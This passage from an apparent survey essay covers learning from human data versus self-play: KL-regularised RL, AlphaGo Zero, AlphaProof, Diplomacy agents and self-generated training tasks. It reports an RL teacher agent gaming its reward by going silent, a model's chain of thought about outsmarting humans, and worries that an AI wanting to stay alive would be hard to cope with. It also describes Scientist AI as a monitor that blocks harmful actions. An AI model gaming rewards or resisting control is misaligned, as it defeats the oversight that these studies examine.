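where Z is the number that makes the total equal 1. The new probability of an output is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

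Suppose the original model would choose an unwanted act 0.1% of the time, and a flaw in the reward function makes that act worth 1 point more than anything else. At β = 0.5, the act's weight is multiplied by e², or about 7.4. Its weight becomes 0.0074 against 0.999 for everything else, so its probability rises to about 0.7%. At β = 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the probability rises to about 96%. The act becomes more likely than not once β falls below about 0.145. So a moderate change in the penalty determines whether the human prior restrains the model.

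The formula treats a brilliant idea the same way as a misdeed. If the original model gives a new proof method a probability of 0.1%, and the method earns an extra point, it too stays rare at β = 0.5 and becomes normal at β = 0.1. A penalty strong enough to suppress unforeseen misconduct also suppresses the unforeseen discoveries that Silver and Sutton want a system to make.

If the original model gives an action a probability of exactly zero, the penalty keeps it at zero, however high the reward. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows why this gives little protection when the original model only imitates the people whom developers trust. A cautious imitator can seldom rule anything out completely. Suppose the people never do a certain thing, but the imitator has seen limited data and gives it a probability of 0.1%. An agent that behaves exactly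 like the imitator incurs no penalty, yet it does that thing one time in a thousand, and its divergence from the people themselves is infinite.

Their main theorem extends this to new situations. It concerns an ideal imitator that considers every possible explanation of the human behaviour it has seen and gives more weight to simpler ones. One explanation might be that these people always act carefully. Another is that they act carefully until a particular event first happens, and from then on do whatever earns the most reward. Until the event happens, both explanations fit the data equally well.

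The second explanation is less plausible only because it takes longer to state. If the extra clause takes 10 bits, the imitator must give that explanation at least 1/2¹⁰, about a thousandth, of the weight of the first. An agent can therefore wait for the event and then pursue reward without restraint, incurring a penalty roughly equal to the length of the clause. Collecting more human data reduces the number of simple events that have never happened before, but extremely slowly. Cohen and colleagues compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

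Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with Mixtral, a base model. An RL agent based on it played a teacher in a written conversation, and the unmodified model played the student. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, based on a second program's rating of how positive the reply was. They limited the KL divergence over the whole conversation to 10 or 20 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. With 10 nats, an agent can always produce any behaviour that the original model would show in about one of every 22,000 conversations.

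The agent with 20 nats learned to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and each empty reply counted as neutral and earned half a point. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. It used much of its 20 nats to start the silence, but staying silent used almost none, because a model that predicts text gives a high probability to a pattern continuing.

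With 10 nats, the agent moved in the same direction but less successfully. GPT-3.5 judged the unmodified model's conversations better than the 20-nat agent's about 89% of the time and better than the 10-nat agent's about 85%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering a student's apologies with silence.

A silent teacher is not a catastrophe, and the experiment used a crude reward. The theorem describes an ideal reasoner that no computer could run, and the experiment did not test the theorem's claim that plans with nearly the highest reward are simple to describe. But the result shows that a small KL divergence from a human-like model doesn't ensure human-like behaviour. It also suggests that developers should monitor the total KL divergence over a conversation rather than the average per token, since a longer conversation leaves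 more room for the behaviour the agent has switched to.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more pessimistic imitator. It assigns each possible action the lowest probability given by any well-supported explanation of the human behaviour. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, so the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With suitable settings, it is very unlikely ever to give an action a higher probability than the real people would, so an agent that stays close to the imitator also stays close to those people. Nobody has a practical way to build such an imitator, and Cohen and colleagues accept that it might limit how far a system could surpass human ability.

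### Faults in the human record

Keeping a model close to human behaviour helps only to the extent that the behaviour is good. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) start from the same mechanism as Byrnes, in which a model adopts the behaviour it observes, and find it alarming. People lie, manipulate and seek power, and they write about it. A model trained on their text learns to continue the writing of many kinds of people, and a prompt can lead it to write like someone no developer would have chosen.

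Even ordinary human traits can become dangerous in an AI system. Most people want to stay alive, and society copes with that, but it would have more trouble coping with a system that wanted the same thing, worked much faster than people and could run as millions of copies. Byrnes and Bengio can both be right about imitation, because human text contains both kindness and deceit. Developers try to reinforce the better traits with further examples and ratings, though the raters also have faults.

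Some values may be wrong even though nearly everyone holds them sincerely. The philosophers Dale and Saad (2024) examine a family of arguments for this view in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*. They borrow the example of someone who believes that baobab trees are native to Australia, then learns that they once took a pill designed to cause that belief. The belief could still be true, but the person no longer has grounds for it.

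According to evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection gave people the values that helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those values were correct. Some of these arguments apply to all of morality, and others only to particular attitudes, such as favouring one's own group or species. Dale and Saad call the arguments extremely controversial, but they argue that even an unsound one matters if it could lead a capable AI system to change its values.

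Imitation gives such a system little guidance. If it imitates people who respond badly to debunking arguments, it learns to respond badly too. Developers who want it to imitate people who respond well have to find them, but the experts disagree, often state their views imprecisely, and have written too little to train a large model. Human ratings have the same problem, because most raters have never considered how to respond to these arguments.

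Learning from experience wouldn't obviously do better. Silver and Sutton describe how experiments overturned mistaken physics, and observation can also correct factual beliefs that support a moral view, such as the belief that animals feel no pain. But no instrument measures whether causing pain is wrong. Byrnes's point that facts alone supply no motives therefore also limits what an agent could learn about right and wrong from observation.

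Dale and Saad think a system should err towards changing its values too little, because a wrong response to a debunking argument could make a safe system dangerous, while a correct response would not make a dangerous system safe. They suggest training systems to ask a human overseer before any high-stakes action.

They also propose a parliament of AI systems with different moral outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. They imagine testing this by giving three copies of GPT-4 different ethical theories and made-up evidence that people believe early death is bad only because they evolved to. The copies would then vote on killing a person, who is in fact fictional, in exchange for a slightly larger budget. The design passes if at least one copy votes against. The approach depends on wrongly doing nothing being safer than wrongly acting, and a parliament that required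 too much agreement might never do anything useful.

### Human text as evidence

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, has proposed training AI on human text without having it imitate that text. The design, which he and his colleagues call Scientist AI, would treat a sentence as a claim someone made, and infer why they made it and whether it is true. Their 2025 paper uses the example "AI will never surpass humans". A language model learns to produce the sentence in suitable contexts, while a Scientist AI would estimate how likely it is to be true, given that certain people wrote it and others wrote the opposite.

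Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a newer version in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. The first step labels the data, recording most text in the form "someone claimed x", with the source and date. It reserves plain statements of fact for direct measurements, completed computations, proven results and hypotheses whose truth the system must estimate. If a character in a novel says she would do anything to stay alive, the system gains evidence about novels and people's fears without acquiring a habit of talking or acting like her.

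A predictor then learns to give probabilities for statements about the world. Its training must never depend on the effects of its answers. An election forecast can influence the election, for example, so a training method that scored published forecasts against the result would favour self-fulfilling forecasts. Scientist AI trains on a fixed dataset to rule this out. When another AI system proposes an action, the predictor can estimate the chance of harm, and a separate program blocks the action if the estimate is too high.

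The newer paper proves that, under its assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Such a predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in the training encourages that. The proof does not cover honest mistakes caused by too little data, or people who misuse the predictor. The whole design also depends on the labelling step, which has a list of requirements but no finished algorithm.

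Human text gives a language model both knowledge and motives. Scientist AI is meant to take only knowledge from it, including knowledge of what people value. People would have to supply the goals separately, by deciding which outcomes count as harm and how much risk to accept.

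## Systems that learned without human examples

Go is a good test of whether a system needs human examples for knowledge and methods, because the rules already define winning. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, first learned to predict human experts' moves and then improved through self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and began by playing at random.

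### How AlphaGo Zero learned

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a board position and produces a probability for every possible move, along with a number between −1 and 1 that estimates whether the player to move will win. The search looks ahead by running 1,600 simulations for each move. Each simulation follows one line of play, favouring moves that have scored well so far and moves that the network rates highly but the search has seldom tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the search updates the average score of every move in that line. The search gradually directs more of its simulations to strong moves.

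The network then learns from the search. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the move leads to good positions and receives 800 of the 1,600 simulations. The search probability of that move, π, is then 50%. After the game, training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

where z is +1 if the player won and −1 if not. The first term moves v towards the actual result. The second, added up over all the possible moves, moves p towards π, which here means from 10% towards 50%. The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small. The next search starts from a better guess, so it finds better moves, and the network learns from those in turn.

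After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version 100–0.

The score exaggerates the disadvantage of human examples, because the two programs also had different networks. Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on the same games. A newer type of network improved play by more than 600 Elo points, and combining two separate networks into one added about 600 more. A lead of 200 Elo points means a 75% chance of winning.

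AlphaGo Master is a fairer comparison for AlphaGo Zero because it used the same learning algorithm, network design and search. However, it started from human games and used some handcrafted descriptions of the board. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. The handcrafted descriptions may explain part of the difference, so even this match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games.

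In a side experiment, Silver and colleagues kept the network the same but trained a second copy to predict moves in amateur games from an online Go server. It correctly predicted 54.3% of moves in a separate set of professional games, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero's network after three days. It also played better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours despite predicting human moves less accurately. The second copy learned only by imitation, with no RL afterwards, so the experiment shows that imitation alone fell short in Go. It is weaker evidence about language models, which are usually trained by imitation followed by RL.

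AlphaGo Zero's network chose the same move as professionals about half the time, although it was not trained on human games. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored some variations that professionals hadn't known. It was slow to learn "ladders", long capturing sequences that human beginners pick up early. Much human knowledge of Go can evidently be learned from the game itself, without human examples.

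### AlphaZero, MuZero and the limits of games

People still gave AlphaGo Zero the complete rules, a scoring method, a network shaped to fit the board, and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. Its successors needed less. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) recounts that this one algorithm mastered Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. MuZero then searched without being given the rules. It learned from self-play to predict the consequences of its moves and used those predictions to look ahead. The real rules still determined the result of each move it played and who won.

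DeepMind described the earlier systems as learning "tabula rasa", from a blank slate. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019) reports a critic's objections that AlphaZero could not have learned the rules or tree search by itself and could not play a variation of a game without further training. The objection about rules applies less to MuZero, but people designed its search too.

AlphaGo Zero exceeded human ability at Go without human examples, but it could play 29 million games in 40 days, each with a definite result. Its success is no evidence that the same approach would work for tasks where one trial takes months or people disagree about what counts as success.

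### AlphaProof

Mathematics is a much larger field than Go, but a computer can still check a proof exactly. Google DeepMind (2024) announced AlphaProof, a system that learns to write such proofs, and *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) explained how it works. AlphaProof writes in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. Each step of a proof is a command called a tactic, and a small trusted program inside Lean checks the finished proof. For example, given a real number x with 3x + 7 = 22, the tactic "linarith", which handles linear arithmetic, proves in one step that x = 5.

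AlphaProof receives a reward of −1 for every tactic, or proof step, so a ten-step proof scores −10 and a shorter one scores better. If the proof splits into parts, only the longest branch counts, which encourages AlphaProof to divide a problem into parts of similar difficulty. As in AlphaGo Zero, a neural network guides a tree search. The network suggests steps and estimates how many remain, and the search tries the suggestions.

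AlphaProof started from human data rather than random steps. Its network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of computer code and mathematical text, passing over them roughly 50 times. It then learned from about 300,000 examples of a position in a proof and the tactic a person had used there, taken from Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics. Silver and Sutton give a figure of about a hundred thousand human proofs for the same stage, while the 300,000 figure, from Hubert and colleagues, counts individual steps.

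The RL stage also needed problems. In Go, every position follows from the empty board, but no single starting point leads to all of mathematics. People had written few problems in Lean, so the team fine-tuned a Gemini language model to translate about one million ordinary problems into about 80 million formal ones, with several versions of each. Experts first translated 2,500 problems by hand as examples for the model. Mistranslations were still useful because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove the resulting statements.

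AlphaProof then repeatedly attempted these problems and learned from every proof or disproof that Lean accepted. This took about 80,000 TPU-days (a TPU is one of Google's AI chips), while producing the translations took about 100,000. Training still used human proofs throughout, with 10% of the material in each round coming from Mathlib and 90% from AlphaProof's own successes.

The share of unfamiliar problems that AlphaProof could solve rose steadily during RL, ending far above the level it had reached by imitating Mathlib. But RL started from a network already trained on human mathematics, so the comparison can't show how far AlphaProof would have got without that training.

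AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Those three included one that only five contestants solved. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth problem. Together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

People and other models also helped with the contest. Experts translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand. Four of these asked for an answer as well as a proof, so a Gemini model proposed hundreds of possible answers, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. For each problem it solved, AlphaProof then spent two to three days training on variations, such as simpler or more general versions, while contestants have nine hours for the whole contest.

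Both unsolved problems were in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement. The translation model was also weakest in this area. In a test on 50 Olympiad problems, it translated a third of the combinatorics problems correctly on the first attempt, compared with 81% of the algebra problems. Poor training problems may therefore partly explain why the two problems went unsolved.

A year after this result, language models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores on the 2025 problems while writing proofs in ordinary language. Hubert and colleagues point out that competition problems draw on a fixed set of known concepts. Research mathematics requires people to invent new concepts and judge which are interesting, and Lean can check whether a proof is correct but not whether the theorem was worth proving.

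### Cooking with a human partner

A system can play Go or prove theorems in Lean without understanding people. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) argues that self-play produces programs that do well against people mainly because the games are competitive. In the paper's example of a competitive game, a program chooses a move that earns 3 points against the best reply, and if the opponent makes a mistake, it earns 7. In the cooperative example, a program begins a joint plan worth 8 points, but if its partner makes a mistake or has a different plan in mind, both get 1.

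Carroll and colleagues tested the idea with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup and serve it for 20 points. They used five kitchen layouts. Some agents learned by playing with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. Another agent learned by RL with a model of a human cook as its partner. To build the model, they recorded around 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen and trained a small network to imitate the players. They used about half of this data for the training partner and the rest to train a second model, which stood in for people in the tests.

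The agents trained without human data scored very well when paired with copies of themselves. When paired with the stand-in for a person, they struggled even to match a program that simply imitated people. The agent trained with the human model did much better than they did.

In a further test, 60 people each played all five kitchens with one of the agents. The agent trained with the human model outscored both others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant but smaller than in the simulations. Carroll and colleagues think the advantage shrank because real people learned to work around a rigid partner, which the stand-in could not do.

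The self-play agents had developed habits that caused no trouble between two copies of the same agent but did with human partners. In a ring-shaped kitchen, their strategy relied on everyone walking in one direction for a given part of the task, and they kept bumping into their human partner until the person gave way. In another kitchen they used only the top pot, so they stood waiting for soup there while their human partner filled the bottom one.

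Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, that the human model helped only by exposing the agent to more varied situations. They thought this unlikely, but suggested that training across many kitchens might help self-play recover much of the lost performance. Later work has sought variety without human data, with some success. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes CoMeDi, which creates partners with deliberately different habits and trains an agent to work with all of them. In the ring-shaped kitchen, its agent averaged more than the 3.25 that people scored with an expert human partner, though the difference was barely significant. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies both the partners and the kitchens. Its agent outperformed earlier methods when paired with imitations of human players, and the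 researchers also tested all the methods with 73 people.

Varied partners help only if the variety includes what people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Self-play partners all make onion soup, though they may make it in different ways. A person who dislikes onions starts a tomato soup, and an agent trained with those partners spoils the soup. The paper proposes adding partners with such preferences to the training, but without human data a designer has to guess which preferences people might have.

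### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players command armies and fleets on a map of Europe and compete for 34 supply centres. They must also cooperate, because a unit often needs another player's support to succeed. Players reveal their orders at the same time. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they must infer one another's intentions from the moves.

DORA, an agent that Anton Bakhtin and three colleagues presented in 2021, learned Diplomacy from scratch through self-play. It was superhuman in a two-player version. In the full game, it did very well with copies of itself but poorly with other players. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compared DORA with several agents that used human games in different ways.

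A player's score in an unfinished game is the square of their number of supply centres, divided by the sum of the squares for all seven players. The average score is therefore one seventh, or about 14.3%. In the first test, each agent played among a varied population of other programs. In the second, four of the agents each played 50 games with six people, who knew that one player was a program but not which one.

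| Agent | Use of human games in training | Score among programs | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | Not tested |
| DNVI-NPU | Starting point, with human-trained move suggestions kept throughout self-play | 20% | Not tested |
| BRBot | Learned the best response to an imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty for departing from human play | 29% | 26% |
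| Diplodocus-High | Stronger penalty for departing from human play | 28% | 27% |

DORA came 32nd of the 43 participants with at least five games, and Diplodocus-High came first. The scores in games with people have standard errors of three or four percentage points, so the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best human players or than BRBot. But the gap between DORA and either version of Diplodocus is much larger than these errors. Three experts who reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which chose one of the Diplodocus agents as their preferred partner.

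DNVI started from human data and then trained through ordinary self-play, much as AlphaGo Master did. In games among programs, it scored only two points more than DORA. It also became worse at predicting human moves as training went on, so RL can evidently weaken a human prior unless something maintains it.

Diplodocus uses a KL penalty to keep play close to human play. In self-play, it models the other players as a mixture of types, some who stay close to human habits and others who depart from them when that improves their results, and it learns the value of each position against such players. It applies only a very small penalty when choosing its own moves, so it can predict human-like behaviour from others without having to copy human mistakes. BRBot models the others as imitating people exactly, including blunders that real players seldom make, and Bakhtin and colleagues think this is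 why it did less well.

### Why more self-play doesn't solve the problem

In games such as chess and Go, two players have opposite interests. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, sound self-play methods for such games converge on a strategy that, if the game is balanced, does not lose on average against any opponent. The agent doesn't need to know how people play. Self-play has no such guarantee in cooperative games, because several strategies may be equally good as long as everyone uses the same one.

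Driving is a simple case. Everyone can drive on the left or everyone can drive on the right, and both conventions prevent collisions. Two agents that learn together will settle on one and score perfectly. If nothing favours either side, they have a 50% chance of choosing the one that local people use. With ten independent conventions of this kind, the chance of matching people on all ten is 1 in 2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. Further self-play doesn't improve the odds, since the agents already have a perfect score and no reason to change.

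Bakhtin and colleagues note that agents free to invent their own language would almost certainly not arrive at English. Carroll and colleagues mention agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that used the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that a partner's newest card was playable, a convention no person would understand at once.

An agent can't work out such conventions from the rules of a task, so it needs some information about people. It can get this from recorded human games or, if it has practised with many kinds of partner, by watching a new partner and adapting during play. Silver and Sutton would count the second source as experience. The cooperative games are therefore evidence against having an agent learn only with copies of itself, but they don't show whether it could learn human conventions by spending a long time among people.

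### Learning from video

Video records how people and objects behave without anyone having to describe it. Meta trained V-JEPA 2 (2025), a system based on LeCun's ideas about world models, on more than a million hours of internet video. The training procedure hid parts of each clip, and the model predicted an abstract summary of what was missing. This stage used no written labels or reward.

Watching video doesn't teach a system what its own actions would do. Meta therefore trained a second model, on top of the first, with fewer than 62 hours of robot arm recordings that included the arms' movements. A user gives the system a picture of the desired result. The system predicts the outcomes of many possible sequences of movements and picks the one whose outcome looks most like the picture. It carries out the first step of that sequence, then plans again.

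V-JEPA 2 controlled robot arms to reach for, grasp and move objects in two laboratories from which it had no training data. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80% for moving unfamiliar objects, though for these tasks people also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages. Such tasks are far simpler than the reasoning in a proof. The results are therefore evidence that video can teach basic physical prediction, but they provide little evidence about whether video can replace text as a source of abstract knowledge.

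V-JEPA 2 also relied on human input, even though it trained without text. People chose what to film and steered the robot arms in the recordings. The model needed little robot data because it had already learned from video how objects usually move, much as AlphaProof learned from human mathematics before it began to practise.

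## Language models trained on tasks a program can check

AlphaProof could practise on its own because Lean checks every proof it writes. RL with verifiable rewards lets ordinary language models practise in a similar way, on problems with a known answer or a set of unit tests. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, a model trained with this kind of RL after pretraining, with no worked examples in between.

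### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. It wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a program scored each answer for its final result and its layout. The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares the answers in a group with one another. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, write the advantage of answer i as

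A_i = [r_i − mean(r)] / std(r)

where r_i is the answer's score, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. Suppose a model writes four answers to 3x + 7 = 22 and only the first is correct. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

Unlike the Olmo method, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives more weight to the rarer result in the group. If three of the four answers are correct, each correct one gets +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73.

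DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students. The contest has 30 problems a year, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The share of the 2024 problems that the model solved in a single attempt rose from about 16% before RL to over 70% afterwards. The model's answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches.

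But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and switched between languages, because the score depended only on the result and the layout. For the next model, R1, DeepSeek brought back supervised fine-tuning before RL, using thousands of long worked examples. Some of the examples came from R1-Zero and were then edited by human annotators. DeepSeek also added a reward for keeping to one language and accepted slightly lower test scores as a result.

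### A model that sets its own exercises

R1-Zero needed no worked solutions, but it did need problems with answers. Absolute Zero, a system by Zhao and colleagues, doesn't need those either, because it sets its own programming tasks. Each task involves a program, an input and the output that the program produces. If the program multiplies a number by 3 and adds 7, the model may have to predict the output for the input 5, which is 22, or find an input that produces 22, which amounts to solving 3x + 7 = 22. In a third type of task, the model gets a short description and some pairs of inputs and outputs, and has to write a program that also works on hidden pairs.

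Python runs every proposed program to find the true output. The system discards programs that crash, that use certain packages capable of damaging the computer, or that give different results on two runs. It then estimates each task's difficulty from the share of attempts, s, in which the model solves it. The reward for proposing the task is

1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

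The formula gives the highest reward to tasks the model nearly always fails, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring tasks of moderate difficulty. With eight attempts, a task the model solves once receives a reward of 0.875, and one it solves four times receives 0.5. A task it never solves receives no reward, since it may be impossible or too hard to learn from.

The best-known version started from Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter programming model. Its average score rose from 56.6 to 61.6 on three programming benchmarks and from 23.9 to 39.1 on six mathematics benchmarks, though it had practised only on code. The mean of these two averages, 50.4, was 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of the same size trained by RL without worked examples. That earlier model had used 57,000 problems from existing datasets.

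In mathematics alone, several models trained on human-written problems still scored higher, the best at 45.8. The overall lead is also small for tests of this size. Two of the mathematics benchmarks are AIME papers with 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score on either by 3.3 points.

The gains depended heavily on the starting model. Coder models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points respectively. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, and its mathematics average rose from 3.4 to 6.8. Training the same Llama model on human-written problems raised its overall score by 4.5 points. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B began ahead of the Coder version in mathematics but finished slightly behind it, which suggests that programming skill helped the Coder model learn from programming tasks.

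Variety in the tasks mattered too. The model normally sees some of its past tasks and is told to write something different. When Zhao and colleagues instead used a fixed prompt for two of the three task types, the general-purpose model's mathematics average fell from 38.4 to 33.1. Training the model to solve tasks but not to propose them lowered its overall average by only 1.4 points. So the pretrained model could already invent useful exercises, and rewarding it for good ones added little.

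The Llama version occasionally produced worrying reasoning. In one chain of thought, it described its aim as "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and conclude that a system that sets its own tasks still needs oversight. A strange sentence isn't evidence that the model had a lasting goal, but the reward did not depend on what the model wrote before its answer.

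### When no program knows the answer

Absolute Zero works only for tasks that Python can run. R-Zero (2025) extends the idea to ordinary mathematics questions. A Challenger writes questions, a Solver answers each one several times, and the most common answer becomes the answer key. R-Zero keeps the questions on which the Solver's accuracy is neither very high nor very low (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, *J-Zero*, 2026).

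An answer key made by majority vote can be wrong. If six of ten attempts give the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the key, and training makes correct answers less likely. The risk is greatest on hard questions, which also bring the Challenger the highest reward.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *V-Zero*, applied the same voting method to questions about images, using about 9,000 unlabeled images, mostly of geometry problems. They kept only questions on which between 30% and 80% of the Solver's answers agreed. Over two rounds, the average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 49.9 to 51.9, while RL on human annotations for the same images raised it to 50.8. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 43.2 to 43.9 in the first round and then stopped improving. Wang and colleagues suggest that the smaller model is more sensitive to errors in the questions and answers it generates.

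A Challenger can also find one type of question that the Solver does badly on and keep writing questions of that type. R-Zero and J-Zero both penalise this by grouping questions with similar wording and reducing the reward for each question in proportion to its group's share of the batch. This penalty can miss questions that need the same method but share few words.

SOAR (2026) has one copy of a model write practice problems for a second copy, and rewards the first copy when the second gets better at a small set of real, difficult problems. The model had failed to solve any of these in 128 attempts. The real problems are human data, but the first copy never sees them. In the experiments, rewarding measured progress avoided the instability and loss of variety common in earlier self-play methods. Whether a practice problem was clear and well formed mattered more than whether its answer was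 right.

Open-ended tasks such as creative writing have no answer to vote on. G-Zero (2026) has the Challenger write hints, uses them to build pairs of better and worse responses, and trains the Solver to prefer the better ones. J-Zero adds a Judge, a reward model that scores every response and is trained along with the other two roles. Chu and colleagues argue that a fixed Judge limits progress, because its scores stop helping the Solver improve once the Solver has learned everything the Judge can distinguish.

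Training the Judge on its own scores would only reinforce the way it already scores. Chu and colleagues instead train it on pairs of responses in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. In half of the method, the Solver's answer counts as better than the Challenger's, since only the Solver is trained to answer questions. In the other half, an answer assembled from solutions to smaller parts of a task counts as better than one written in a single step.

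They tested these assumptions by asking another AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, to pick the better response in each pair. It chose the Solver's answer over the Challenger's 88% of the time in the first round and about 66% later on. It chose the assembled answer only 21% of the time at first and less than half the time in the first three rounds, but 70% to 80% of the time later. So one of the two sources of training data was mostly wrong at the start, but the Judge still improved.

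The table gives average scores for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, taking each method at its best round.

| Method | Tasks with checkable answers | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| G-Zero | 47.4 | 10.9 |
| R-Zero | 49.6 | 12.7 |
| J-Zero with a fixed Judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

R-Zero and G-Zero peaked in the second round and then got worse, while J-Zero was still improving after ten. But even with a fixed Judge, J-Zero achieves more than half of its total gain on open-ended tasks and over 80% of it on the others. The Judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model trained on preferences that its developers collected using both people and AI. Although *J-Zero* has "zero data" in its title, much of its advantage may come from human judgements stored in that model.

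### What many attempts can reveal

All these methods raise scores, but a higher score can mean either that a model has learned new reasoning or that it more reliably uses what it learned in pretraining. Researchers try to separate the two by comparing pass@k at small and large numbers of attempts (k).

Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on each attempt. If it gets 128 attempts per problem and one success is enough, it scores 1 − 0.98¹²⁸, or about 92%. A second model, perhaps the result of RL, always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest, so it scores 60% with any number of attempts. The second model is far more useful, but the base model solves more problems when both get 46 or more attempts at each.

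Measuring pass@k directly with only k attempts gives noisy results. Researchers usually generate a larger number of answers, n, count the c correct ones, and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, there are 252 ways to choose five of them, and 56 of these contain no correct answer. The estimate of pass@5 is therefore 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

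Yue and colleagues used this measure to compare models before and after RL, in mathematics, programming and problems involving images. As in the example, the models trained by RL did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine percentage points ahead of its RL-trained version at 128 attempts.

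They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, through GRPO training on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | New problems, 1 attempt | New problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
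| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model's single-attempt scores on new problems rose mostly in the first 150 training steps. After that, it kept improving on the problems it practised but only a little on new ones, and the range of new problems it could solve at all shrank faster.

The models also solved largely the same problems before and after RL. On the 2024 AIME, a Qwen base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and its RL version solved 19, all among those 23. In a set of programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL version solved 20, including only one that the starting model had not solved. For two AIME problems, Yue and colleagues measured how likely the base model was to produce the RL model's answers, and found that they were among its most likely answers.

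"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" argues that RL mostly makes a model choose correct reasoning paths it could already find. A language model has vastly more possible actions than a Go program, so it would almost never earn a reward if it started from random text. Pretraining on human text makes useful attempts possible, but it also keeps those attempts close to what the model already does. The six RL algorithms tested gave similar results. When the models were allowed many attempts at each problem, making the RL model's output as random as the base model's narrowed the base model's lead but did not close it.

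Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's worked solutions, widened the range of problems a model could solve. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that learned from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Worked examples can therefore introduce methods that practice scored by a program did not find in these experiments.

The findings also affect how to interpret Absolute Zero, which shares several authors with the paper that reported them. Its benchmark scores are based on one answer per problem, so they show that the model became more reliable but not whether it can solve problems it couldn't solve before.

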